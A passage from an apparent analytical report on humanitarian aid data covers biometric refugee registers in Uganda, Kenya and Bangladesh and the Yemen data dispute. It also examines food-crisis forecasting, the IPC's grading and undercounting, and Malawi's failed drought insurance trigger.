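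At the distribution point, false non-matches matter more. If a million people collect rations each month, a 1% false non-match rate would mean 10,000 failed checks a month. Most of these people lose only a few minutes if staff can try another finger or look at a photograph, but they lose their food if the scanner's result is final. The errors also tend to affect the same people every month, because their fingerprints remain worn.

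### What verification found in Uganda

Agencies defend biometrics mainly as a protection against fraud and diversion (the theft or misuse of aid). Uganda is a good test of that defense because officials used biometrics to check an entire refugee population and published what they found.

In 2016 and 2017, an average of 2,000 South Sudanese refugees reached Uganda each day, and 8,000 on some days, which overwhelmed the government's registration system. Aid workers complained for more than a year that the official numbers were inflated, according to The African Mirror. The allegations became a scandal in February 2018. Between March and October, the government and UNHCR asked every refugee to come forward and enrol in BIMS.

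The results, which UNHCR (2018) announced with the Ugandan prime minister's office, showed 1,092,213 people present out of the 1,444,856 on the register, leaving 352,643 missing. Relatives said that 158,533 people had left for unknown destinations and that another 34,174 had returned to their home countries. A further 3,931 had died, and 1,489 turned out to be Ugandan. The 9,481 people who had registered more than once accounted for less than 3% of the gap. Officials said they had closed 255,490 records, but the reasons they listed account for only 207,608.

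Most of the discrepancy therefore came to light because people did not turn up, which an agency could discover with a roll call. Biometrics did make cheating harder. Early in the exercise, officials turned away some 35,000 people who had already been verified elsewhere or were impersonating somebody. Many of them might have passed without fingerprint checks.

Some of the people who failed to appear were real, although The African Mirror calls 300,000 of the missing "ghost refugees". About 80,000 people may have gone home to South Sudan in the preceding months. Refugees in cities received no aid, so they had little reason to attend. Others among the missing had probably never existed. Two-fifths of the absentees whom relatives reported were children aged 3 to 12. Staff did not fingerprint children under five, so scanners could not detect when a family registered the same child several times.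 Officials saw some families try this.

People whose records were complicated, for example by a change in the family or a case that officials had closed in the old database, went to a "litigation desk", according to UNHCR's *Verification Exercise Weekly Report*. Those who missed the exercise had two months to come forward. Both measures protected real refugees from being removed from the register because they had been ill or away.

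The exercise cost $11 million, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees*. That is about $31 for each missing person. WFP's plan for 2027 implies an average cost of about $134 for each person it assists. At that rate, the exercise would have paid for itself within a year if roughly a quarter of the missing records had been drawing food. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different years and places, but it suggests that checking a badly inflated register can be good value. Spending the same money on a register with few false records would mostly inconvenience honest people.

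The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) had meanwhile audited UNHCR's work in Uganda. UNHCR had paid the government $14.6 million from 2015 to 2017 to set up and run a registration platform but rarely had access to the data it needed for planning and checking, according to The EastAfrican's *UN audit unearths more rot in Uganda refugee program*. Earlier access might have exposed the problem before it affected a quarter of the register.

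Fingerprinting refugees would not have prevented some other losses. About 15,000 solar lamps worth $279,860 disappeared, and UNHCR paid $320,000 for an empty parking lot that nobody could show a title to. A biometric check can confirm who collects a ration, but it can't show whether an official stole food before it reached the distribution point or whether somebody took it from the recipient afterwards.

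In a separate statement, UNHCR (2018) accepted the auditors' recommendations and listed its reforms, including new registration procedures, more oversight staff and a call centre for complaints. OIOS (2026) examined 2022 to 2024 and judged that UNHCR recognised most of its wider problems with fraud but still had no coordinated approach to them. By then BIMS was about a decade old. Biometrics can prevent one kind of fraud, but agencies overpromise when they present them as the answer to diversion.

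OIOS's *Audit of the Biometric Identity Management System* (2016) called for a stronger strategy for introducing BIMS worldwide, more guidance for country offices, and operational rules on data protection. By then, UNHCR had been collecting refugees' fingerprints in Kenya for years, and it also held the prints of some people who were not refugees.

### Kenyans on the refugee register

During droughts in the 1990s and 2000s, Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity went to refugee camps for food, water and medical care. Parents registered their children as refugees, and some families stayed for only a few hours. UNHCR registered refugees for the Kenyan government until 2014 and collected fingerprint images from 2007. By 2016 the government was solely responsible for registration, and that year UNHCR gave it access to its database, which included about 40,000 Kenyans, according to Human Rights Watch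 (2025).

All Kenyans must apply for a national identity card at 18. Officials compare each applicant's fingerprints with the refugee register and reject anyone who appears there. The software matched these 40,000 people correctly, since the child registered in the camp and the adult applying for the card were the same person. But officials wrongly treated a refugee record as proof of foreign nationality. They were using a system designed to ensure that each person received only one ration to decide who was a citizen, so more accurate matching would only have led to more wrongful rejections.

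Without an identity card, people could not open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. Human Rights Watch interviewed 16 of them in 2021 and 2022. One man completed a technology course in Nairobi but could not graduate, because he needed an identity card to rent the gown. Another had to let his brother register his two children as the brother's own.

UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had referred the people it registered to Kenya's National Registration Bureau, which took their fingerprints and could use them to identify Kenyans. This safeguard would have been unlikely to identify a Kenyan child, because Kenya doesn't issue identity cards to children and so had no earlier fingerprints to compare.

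The people affected discovered the error when clerks turned them away. The government's refugee commissioner says it discovered the problem in 2016, but one man had filed a court case over it in 2012, which he lost. Officials began vetting people in 2015 and again in 2019. By 2021 they had cleared more than 19,000 people in two counties, according to Haki na Sheria, a local rights organisation. Many of those people still couldn't get cards because their names remained on the refugee register. Other people couldn't pass the vetting because it required documents such as their grandparents' identity cards.

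Haki na Sheria and three of the people affected sued in August 2021. One of them, Sahal Amin, was eight when his uncle registered him as a refugee in 2003, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025). Amin left the camp after four years, finished school and trained as a teacher. A vetting committee cleared him in August 2020, but his name was still on the register when the court ruled in January 2025.

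The government argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune by lying. Judge John Onyiego accepted that they had lied but called them victims of circumstances, and held that nobody loses citizenship by registering as a refugee. He gave officials 60 days to remove everyone they had cleared from the refugee records. He said he had no power to declare the others citizens, but ordered officials to restart vetting them.

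The judge rejected the claim that UNHCR had violated people's rights by sharing their data, because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. He had excluded an expert report on data protection from Privacy International, a campaign group, because nobody had asked permission to submit it. UNHCR, which has legal immunity as a UN agency, took no part in the case. The judgment therefore does not settle whether an agency does wrong by sharing a register without warning the people in it.

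In April 2026, more than a year after the 60-day deadline, the commissioner said that officials had cleared at least 14,000 people and had 26,000 to go, according to *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026). She said the work was slow because intelligence officers had to guard against fraud. That is a legitimate concern, since a foreigner could also claim to be a Kenyan who registered by mistake, but it doesn't explain why people who have passed the checks still have no cards. One of them, Adan Gure, was cleared after vetting in 2020 and told that his card would arrive within three months.

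Human Rights Watch found that UNHCR had no procedure for people to request the removal of their records. Such a procedure would have helped far more than better scanners, especially if families could have used it before their children turned 18.

### The Rohingya register

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape mass killings by Myanmar's army. From June 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees and issued them "Smart Cards", which they needed to get aid. Bangladesh also used the data to ask Myanmar which refugees it would take back.

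By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). UNHCR said it had not helped draw up the lists, but that those sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration. Registering for food thus led to many refugees' details being passed to the government they had fled.

The two organisations disagree about whether the refugees consented. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said that nobody had asked for their permission at registration. Staff did ask the other one, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Refugees received a receipt in English that recorded whether they had agreed, but only three of the 24 could read it. One of these three found "yes" ticked, although nobody had asked him the question.

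UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) gave a very different account. It reported that staff had asked refugees separately, in their own languages, whether their data could be shared with Myanmar, and had confirmed each family's answer at least twice. It also reported that families who refused received the same aid as everyone else. But UNHCR acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

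There were only 24 interviews, and 21 were with people whom Myanmar had already approved for return, so they can't show how common the problem was. But the English receipt is physical evidence of a poor consent process. UNHCR said that the vast majority of refugees had agreed, but it didn't say how many refused. That number would have been useful, because the lists covered about 94% of the roughly 880,000 refugees in Bangladesh. UNHCR's own rules required it to study the risks in a data protection impact assessment before sharing the data. It told Human Rights Watch that it had carried out several risk assessments but not a full impact assessment.

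Bangladesh had not forced anyone on the lists to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. But all 21 of the approved refugees had gone into hiding in other camps because they feared deportation. The lists remain in use. In April 2025 Myanmar confirmed that 180,000 of the people on them were eligible to return, DW reported, although the country was by then at war and under military rule.

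In 2025, 300 to 400 Rohingya families in two older camps lost their food aid because they refused to give fingerprints and iris scans, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). The families, many of whom had lived there since the early 1990s, feared that Bangladesh or Myanmar would obtain their data. UNHCR replied that biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence when money is short. It also said that the families could still get health care, but refugees disputed this.

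These families were as hungry as before, and officials had known them for decades. UNHCR could reasonably have worried that exceptions would encourage others to refuse. But it could have checked a few hundred families in other ways, such as with photographs and existing ration cards, at little risk to a programme serving about a million people. Cutting off their food put the integrity of the register ahead of its purpose, which was to get aid to people who needed it.

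Access to the register has also widened. In March 2025 UNHCR agreed to share Rohingya data with Bangladesh's Election Commission, which issues national identity cards, according to DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025). UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists other bodies that will have access, including the passport department, the telecoms regulator and the home and foreign ministries. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar. The same document warns refugees that they may be deregistered and lose aid if they refuse to let the agencies process their data.

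The government wants to stop Rohingya from obtaining Bangladeshi passports and voting, and the new connection detects such attempts. As in Kenya, it also flags citizens who were registered as refugees. When Mizanur Rahman, a 21-year-old Bangladeshi, applied for a passport to work in Saudi Arabia, his fingerprints matched a refugee record because his father had registered the whole family for relief after 2017. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* found at least 420 Bangladeshi families in the same position in one area, and officials had received about 1,000 requests to remove names. Some camp leaders and registration workers had taken bribes to enrol Bangladeshis, so the fraud controls had failed at registration.

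Each request goes from the refugee commissioner to the district administration and back before it reaches UNHCR. Bangladesh at least has a process for this, and UNHCR says it removes people once the government confirms their citizenship. But people have to discover the error themselves, usually when they are refused a passport, and admit to registering illegally.

Connecting large databases also increases the number of false matches. The joint register held 1,189,213 people in March 2026, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026), and Bangladesh has more than 100 million registered voters. Comparing a million refugees with 100 million citizens takes 100 trillion comparisons. If one comparison in a billion gave a false match, the search would produce 100,000 of them, so a search on this scale needs a much higher threshold for declaring a match than a camp register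 does. Some of the people wrongly flagged would be citizens who had never been in a camp and had no obvious way to explain the match.

### Yemen's dispute over who holds the data

In Kenya and Bangladesh, people suffered because a government could search an aid register. In Yemen, WFP tried to keep control of the register and ended up suspending aid.

The Houthi movement controls Sana'a, Yemen's capital, and most of the north. In 2018 WFP heard growing reports that its food was on sale in Sana'a's markets. It investigated and announced in December that at least one local partner had committed fraud, and that some people on its lists were not receiving their rations. WFP wanted to register recipients biometrically so that it could check who collected the food. Houthi officials objected, saying it was illegal for a foreign agency to control Yemenis' data.

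Months of negotiation failed, and in June 2019 WFP suspended part of its food aid in Sana'a. The decision affected 850,000 people, though WFP continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. The two sides reached an agreement in August, and distribution resumed after a pause of about two months.

WFP had found theft, and an agency that tolerates theft by an armed movement may end up financing that movement. But the people who lost their rations had not stolen anything. If biometrics had recovered a tenth of each month's food for recipients in Sana'a, it would have taken 20 months to make up for the two months they missed. If biometrics had recovered half, it would have taken four. The case for suspending aid therefore depended on how much food was being diverted and how much of that diversion biometrics could have stopped.

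## Forecasting food crises and releasing money early

Even an agency with a flawless register has to decide early where to send food, because food can take months to buy and ship. IPC analysts project how areas' grades will change, and machine-learning models now make similar predictions. Some governments and agencies also use triggers that release money based on a forecast. Mistakes at this stage affect whole districts. If a forecast misses a drought, no household in the district gets early help, even if the agency could have ranked households accurately.

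### How the IPC grades an area

About twenty organisations run the IPC, which covers more than 30 countries. Much of West Africa uses a similar system, the Cadre Harmonisé. In each country, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year. Michelson, Baylis and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, describe how these groups work and estimate that their grades help direct about $6 billion in aid a year.

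The analysts start with indicators from household surveys, including the Food Consumption Score, the reduced Coping Strategies Index and the Household Hunger Scale, which records whether people went to bed hungry or spent a whole day and night without eating. Each indicator implies a phase, but the indicators often disagree. In one district, 28% of people might be in phase 3 or worse based on their diets, 12% based on their coping strategies and 20% based on the hunger scale. The analysts therefore also look at food prices, fighting, markets and natural disasters, and debate privately until they agree on how many people are in each phase.

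An area's overall grade is the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. Suppose analysts put 50,000 of a district's 100,000 people in phase 1, 32,000 in phase 2, 14,000 in phase 3 and 4,000 in phase 4. Only 18% are in phase 3 or worse, so the district is in phase 2, "stressed". If the analysts moved 2,000 people from phase 2 to phase 3, the district would be in phase 3, "crisis", which calls for urgent action under IPC guidance. The 18,000 people already in phase 3 or 4 would be just as hungry as before.

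An area is in famine, phase 5, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. If analysts have clear evidence for only two of these three thresholds, they can still classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" when they judge that the area has probably crossed the third.

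De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue in *Rethinking current famine classification* that using the same death-rate threshold for every country can hide the nature of a famine's effects. The threshold also makes a famine finding useless as an early warning, because many people have already died by the time analysts can make one. A Phase 3 classification should prompt help before then.

### What a forecasting model predicts

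IPC groups assess the present and project grades some months ahead, but they meet too rarely to follow a fast-moving crisis. A model can update its predictions daily.

To build a forecasting model, developers first choose a target variable, such as the IPC phase or the share of people with poor diets. They then assemble a table of past records, typically food prices, rainfall, counts of violent incidents and answers to phone surveys. Each row pairs the information available for a district in one month with the target some months later, a gap called the lead time. With a lead time of three months, the row for March contains March's prices and the target for June. An algorithm searches for combinations of conditions that tended to come before a crisis, such as expensive maize after poor rains.

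Developers should test the model on a later period than the one they trained it on. If they shuffle the months instead, the model may be trained on May and July 2023 and tested on June. It can then get June right by copying the neighbouring months, but a real forecast made in May couldn't use July's data.

A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, usually persistence, which assumes that next season's grade will match this season's. Persistence is hard to beat because hunger tends to last.

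A high accuracy score may mean little unless it is compared with how often a forecast of no change would have been right. The Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology checked analysts' projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025 against the phases later assigned. The IPC's projections were exactly right about 65% of the time, and those of FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning network that uses the same five phases, about 62%. More than 90% of the wrong projections missed by a single phase, according to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*. If Somali districts stayed in the same phase 60% of the time, these projections were barely better than assuming no change, but if districts did so only 30% of the time, the projections were much better.

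### The models in use

In January 2020, WFP launched HungerMap Live, a public website that tracks hunger in more than 90 countries. Its first models estimated current hunger in places without recent surveys. Giulia Martini and colleagues described this approach in *Nature Food* in 2022, and their models explained up to 81% of the variation in how many people had insufficient diets. Some of that variation consists of lasting differences between places, so much of a model's score could come from learning that Yemen is hungrier than its neighbours. But an agency deciding where to send food next month needs to know where hunger is getting worse.

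In April 2026, WFP released HungerMap Live 2.0, which added forecasts. According to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), WFP staff in Somalia used it to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu. The agency then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's food security analysis in Somalia, said the agency had known about the need before children's malnutrition led to displacement or death.

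This is encouraging, but a single success can't show how good the forecasts are. WFP would have to publish whether the system flagged each district and what happened there. Renk also acknowledged that better evidence doesn't make the shortage of aid acceptable. WFP could reach only one in ten Somalis in need, so the system mainly helps choose which hungry districts there get aid first.

*Predicting Food Crises*, a 2020 paper by a World Bank team led by Bo Andrée, reported that statistical forecasts compared favourably with experts' outlooks, particularly at longer lead times. In 2023 Ananth Balashankar and colleagues added indicators drawn from 11.2 million news articles to a model covering 21 countries. The indicators improved its predictions up to 12 months ahead compared with models that used no text. This is plausible because newspapers may report a failed harvest long before anyone surveys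 the affected families.

The World Bank also publishes the World Food Security Outlook, which combines economic projections, development indicators and hunger monitoring to estimate, years in advance, how many people in each country will be severely food-insecure. The April 2026 edition projected that the world total would exceed one billion by 2028. These national forecasts can help a lender decide how much money to set aside, but they aren't detailed enough for WFP to decide whether to send a truck to Burhakaba.

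### Few crises, many alarms

New crises are rare, which makes even a good model produce many false alarms. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 district-months (one district in one month), of which 50 are crises. The model catches 80% of the crises and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other district-months:

- correct alarms: 80% of 50 = 40
- false alarms: 10% of 950 = 95
- share of alarms that are correct: 40 / 135 ≈ 30%

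The table compares this model with a stricter version, which catches half the crises and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. It also includes two forecasts that need no model. For the persistence forecast, we assume that 40 of the 50 crises continue from the month before, 10 are new, and 10 other crises have just ended.

| Forecast | Alarms | Crises caught | Alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
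|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 of 50 | – | 95% |
| Repeat last month's grade | 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 98% |
| Model | 135 | 40 of 50 | 30% | 90% |
| Stricter model | 44 | 25 of 50 | 57% | 96% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a forecast that never warns anybody is 95% accurate. Persistence looks best in the table, but it misses all 10 new crises. If the model catches eight of those, it gives an agency warnings that last month's map could not. Developers should therefore report results for new crises separately, because early action can help most there.

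How many false alarms to accept depends on what they cost. If early aid costs $1 million per district, acting on every alarm from the stricter model costs $44 million and reaches 25 crises. Using the looser model costs $91 million more and reaches another 15, or about $6.1 million for each extra crisis. The extra spending is worthwhile only if early aid prevents more than $6.1 million of harm per crisis. This calculation overstates the loss from false alarms, though, because cash still helps poor families when the rains turn out well. If money spent on a false alarm does half as much good as it costs, that threshold falls to about $3.5 million.

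The two errors also harm different people. When a forecast misses a crisis, families sell their animals or eat the seed they need for planting. After a false alarm, the donor loses some money, and people in another district lose the help that money would have bought. A developer who tunes a model for overall accuracy counts both errors equally, which few agency officials would do.

### Agreeing on a trigger

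Agencies agree on triggers in advance so that they don't have to argue about releasing money while a drought develops. According to Anticipation Hub, the Somali Red Crescent Society's drought trigger combines FEWS NET's hunger projections with an index of rainfall over the previous 12 months. Requiring both avoids releasing money for a dry spell that hurts nobody, but the trigger can fail if either source does.

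That nearly happened in January 2025, when the forecast met the conditions just as the US government's freeze on foreign aid shut FEWS NET down. The partners had to consider whether they could use IPC projections instead. The later comparison showed that this would have changed the trigger, because FEWS NET had projected phases 4 and 5 considerably more often than the IPC, in some districts by more than 10 percentage points of all months. A threshold set for FEWS NET data would therefore release money less often with IPC data, although both use the same scale, so it has to be set again when the source changes.

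A badly chosen average can also stop a trigger from working. Under a four-year scheme supported by Britain and the World Bank, Malawi bought contracts meant to pay out when a national index showed drought. Whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold, so the scheme never paid.

### Malawi's drought of 2016

Malawi's next attempt is the best-documented case of a trigger failing. In 2015 the government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. Reeves (2017) investigated the failure in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance. ARC's own account (African Risk Capacity, 2016) agrees on most of the facts.

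ARC's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite data to estimate whether enough rain has fallen for a chosen crop. It combines any shortfall with fixed information about people's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for a policy that would pay out if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above $58.58 million, up to a maximum of $30 million.

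The rains failed in Malawi in the 2015/16 season, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May the national assessment committee, working with WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model put the number affected by drought at 20,594, and Malawi received no money. The model also placed those people in two districts in the centre of the country, whereas the committee's field studies found the worst conditions in the south.

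ARC first checked the satellite rainfall data, which matched Malawi's own ground measurements, and the model had worked as designed. ARC then carried out fieldwork and household surveys with researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who found that the model wrongly assumed farmers were growing maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to 90-day maize, which the researchers estimated made up 60% of the crop. This maize has less time than long-season maize to recover if rain comes after a dry spell, and that year's pattern of rain happened to be especially bad for it.

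With the crop corrected, the model's estimate rose from about 20,000 people to 2 million. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November. The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive it in May 2016 and start distributing food by August.

An interim ARC analysis suggested that the wrong assumption arose because the people setting up the model had concentrated on making it reproduce past droughts, when farmers grew the older maize. The model fitted those droughts well as a result, so no test against them would have exposed the mistake, though asking farmers what they had planted would have. Malawi's government had agreed to the assumption, even though it and its donors had been promoting the faster-growing seed.

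ARC concluded that its model was sound but that someone had entered the wrong crop, and it rejected ActionAid's findings, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Reeves argued that the model also ignored rising food prices, damage from the previous year's floods and drought, and the stage of growth at which the crop ran short of water. The model worked as its designers intended, but even its corrected estimate was less than a third of the 6.5 million people who needed food. It counted only people affected by a lack of rain for maize, whereas the committee counted everyone who would go hungry. A government that buys such a policy to feed its people is not covered for hunger from other causes.

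Malawi discovered the error only because an independent survey's results differed so much from the model's, and it had no formal way to contest the payout decision. ARC confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing such decisions. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat refused a review and that the government had to appeal to the board. In September the finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the final sum. ARC denied that it had negotiated and said it had simply corrected the crop used in the model. Malawi got the money only after months of press coverage and lobbying.

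The payout came to about $1.25 for each person in need, or 2% of the response's expected cost of $395 million. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season. But the insurance could work. In the 2014/15 season, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal had received $26 million from ARC for $8 million in premiums.

African Risk Capacity (ARC) now compares its model with information from the ground after every insured season, according to its *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021) on Malawi. Checking the model before the season would be even more useful. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk fund run by the World Bank, developed a way to measure how much the model's results depend on its assumptions, and applied it to maize in Malawi. If one doubtful assumption can change the estimate from 20,000 people to 2 million, someone should verify it before the policy is signed.

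### Kenya's first drought activation

Kenya's experience in 2025 was better. WFP activated its first drought trigger there during the poor short rains of October to December. WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* records that early warnings reached 460,000 people and 64,600 received cash, with extra support for young children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women.

The money for the trigger had a great advantage over ordinary aid because it was already in place and could not be diverted to another emergency. WFP had stopped its relief for drought-affected Kenyans in April, in a year when its funding in the country fell by 35%.

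Unlike Malawi's trigger, Kenya's worked in the sense that a drought came and money went out during the season. But the payout was small. Analysts projected that 2.12 million Kenyans would be in phase 3 or worse by January 2026, and the number of people who received cash was equivalent to 3% of that total. WFP believes the early help allowed families to protect their assets, but confirming that would take a comparison with similar families who received no cash.

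### Do analysts undercount hunger?

Many forecasts are scored against the IPC's grades, and some models are trained on them. If the grades are wrong, an accurate forecast can score badly.

Michelson and colleagues examined nearly 10,000 IPC area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and found that working groups tended to understate their numbers. Donors tend to suspect the IPC of exaggerating. The researchers had earlier interviewed more than 20 humanitarian analysts and decision-makers, whose common worry was that working groups inflated their numbers to attract money.

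The first test looked for bunching around the 20% threshold for phase 3. If analysts reported what they saw, the number of areas should change smoothly from one level of hunger to the next. Instead, there were 46% more areas than expected at about 15%, just below the threshold. There were 15% fewer than expected at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. Groups trying to attract money would have produced a cluster of areas just above the threshold.

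In the second test, the researchers averaged the indicators for each area in 1,849 assessments for which they had the original data. By these averages, 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The groups had therefore missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Counting by the most alarming indicator in each area gave 488.2 million. The researchers roughly estimated that only 6.5% of the missed people were in areas near the threshold, so abolishing the 20% rule would leave most of the gap.

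The gap was wider where the indicators differed more. In the district where they gave 28%, 12% and 20%, the average is 20%, just enough for phase 3, but a cautious group might settle on 15%. Baylis suggested in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that analysts undercount when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggerating.

These findings don't prove that 66 million people went uncounted, because an average of imperfect indicators can also be wrong. Eating wild plants, for example, is a sign of desperation in some places but normal in others, and local analysts may rightly discount it where it is normal. The researchers still found undercounting when they dropped each indicator in turn, which makes that explanation less likely. Some groups may also have taken expected aid into account. Only Afghanistan had enough data to check this,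 and the results were inconclusive. The researchers found no undercounting at phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer.

The IPC deserves some credit for the evidence, since it commissioned the same researchers in 2022 to do the first external study of its accuracy. According to EDGE Lab (2024), the research group that Baylis leads, the study found that the severity grades were highly consistent with the IPC's own guidance, even though the groups counted fewer people in crisis than the reference points implied. The study suggested pairing automated analyses with written reasons for the final decision. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defends weighing many kinds of evidence and reaching a consensus, though it discusses Gaza rather than the undercount. Consensus is a reasonable approach when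 indicators conflict. Publishing an automatic estimate beside the agreed figure would keep that judgement and show how far the analysts had departed from the data.

*CARI and IPC Alignment Study* (Rose and Collins, 2025), which WFP sponsored, found that WFP's household measure, CARI, also tends to show more hunger than the IPC does. This is only weak evidence that the IPC undercounts hunger, because CARI draws on some of the same survey answers.

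The undercount can make a forecasting model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 10 of the 950 quiet district-months in the earlier example were really crises that cautious analysts had graded as phase 2, and the model raised an alarm for eight of them. The test would count those eight alarms as errors, even though 48 of the 135 alarms were actually correct, or 36% instead of 30%. A developer who retrained the model to remove those eight alarms would raise its score but make it worse at finding hungry people.

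### Missing surveys and political pressure

Analysts and models both depend on interviews that ask families what they have eaten, and these interviews are becoming less common. WFP conducted 1.1 million household interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration cut their data staff by around 40%. In March 2026, only two of the 18 countries in the Cadre Harmonisé round could support the analysis with newly collected data.

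The World Bank estimated that 44 million people in crisis in 2025 were living in countries without usable official data, out of 335 million in its full sample. That is 13%, although the Bank described it as nearly one in three. Even 13% matters because the gaps are not random. Researchers at Tufts University interviewed analysts working on South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen, who attributed missing data largely to insecurity, lack of official permission and lack of money. War and obstruction also cause hunger, so a model tested only where surveys are possible may look more reliable than it is in the worst-affected places.

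Models can fill some of the gaps. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) argues that AI and satellite data can help, but that reliable decisions still need regular household surveys. A satellite can detect a failed crop, but not whether a family has savings or a relative abroad who sends money. New surveys are also needed to find out whether a model has gone wrong, as one did when Malawi's farmers changed the maize they grew.

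The interruption of FEWS NET showed how much can depend on one funder. The US government set it up in the 1980s, and aid groups far beyond Washington came to rely on it. Context, a news outlet, reported that the company managing it was ordered to stop work on 27 January 2025 and that the FEWS NET website went offline two days later. When it relaunched, FEWS NET (2025) called this a "brief pause". The pause lasted through June and disrupted two of the year's three regular rounds of analysis, so only one round informed the World Bank's first estimate for 2025.

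More gaps followed in August 2026, when FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular outlook on food needs (NPR, *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026). The United States had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, head of the charity Refugees International, accused the administration of not wanting its own system to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September. Whatever the motive, a government that both funds the warnings and decides how much aid to give has a conflict of interest.

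Governments of hungry countries also have reasons to resist findings of severe hunger, since a famine can frighten investors and embarrass officials. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy, warned in NPR's report that a monitoring system loses credibility if governments can influence where it collects data.

Politics can distort even how people read a finding, as in Gaza. The IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate on 22 August 2025, on "reasonable evidence", and Israel rejected the finding. On 19 December, after a ceasefire and an increase in aid, the IPC found no famine. The later finding is not evidence that analysts invented the famine, because the extra food can explain why it ended. De Zwarte and colleagues describe the August declaration as "retracted", but *Global Hunger Monitor Confirms No Famine in Gaza* (2025), from FDD, a think tank sympathetic to Israel, describes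 the December finding as a new assessment following the increase in aid. That reading fits better with the *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), which still lists famine in parts of Gaza in 2025.

### Scoring a forecast that prompted aid

If a forecast of hunger brings in enough food to prevent it, the forecast looks mistaken. "If they're correct and effective, they're always wrong," Michelson said of such forecasts in UC Santa Barbara's article.

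A forecasting model appears less accurate as aid prevents more of the crises it predicts. Suppose a model predicts crises in 100 districts, and 80 of them would have one without aid. An agency sends aid to half the districts and prevents 20 of those crises. A later survey finds 60 districts in crisis, so the model appears to have been right 60% of the time instead of 80%.

The problem gets worse if developers retrain the model on those results. Its data don't record the aid, so the new version learns that drought and high prices did not lead to a crisis in the 20 rescued districts. Next time, it may predict that those districts will be safe, and the agency may send nothing.

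Somalia's record shows how hard the effect is to isolate. When analysts projected that a district would reach phase 4, it turned out to be in a milder phase more often than in phase 4. Aid may have arrived in time, the analysts may have been too pessimistic, or they may have issued their most severe projections when random errors in the data made conditions look worse than they were. The recorded phases alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

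One partial answer is to score the parts of a forecast that aid can't change, such as rainfall or the size of the harvest. This would not have been enough in Malawi, where the rainfall data were right. Forecasters can also state how much aid they assume. In July 2026 the IPC warned that more than two-thirds of Gaza's people could face acute hunger by the end of the year as agencies cut aid for lack of funds, according to Reuters' *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (2026). If donors restored the funding and hunger fell, that would not make the warning wrong, because it described what could happen under the cuts.

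Agencies could learn more from the triggers by comparing districts whose forecasts barely crossed the threshold with districts that narrowly missed it. Both groups may face almost the same drought, but only the first gets money, so comparing hunger afterwards gives a reasonable estimate of what the aid achieved. The districts that narrowly missed also show how accurate the forecast was when aid didn't affect the outcome. Since most triggers release money only once every few years, agencies would have to pool their records to have enough districts to compare.

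## Building a score that ranks households

Once an agency has chosen which districts to help, it has to choose among the families in them, and when money is short it often ranks them with a score. Analysts derive the score from a survey of spending in a few thousand households and then apply it to everyone on the register, so nobody has measured the spending of most of the families whose aid depends on the score.

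### Fitting and testing a formula

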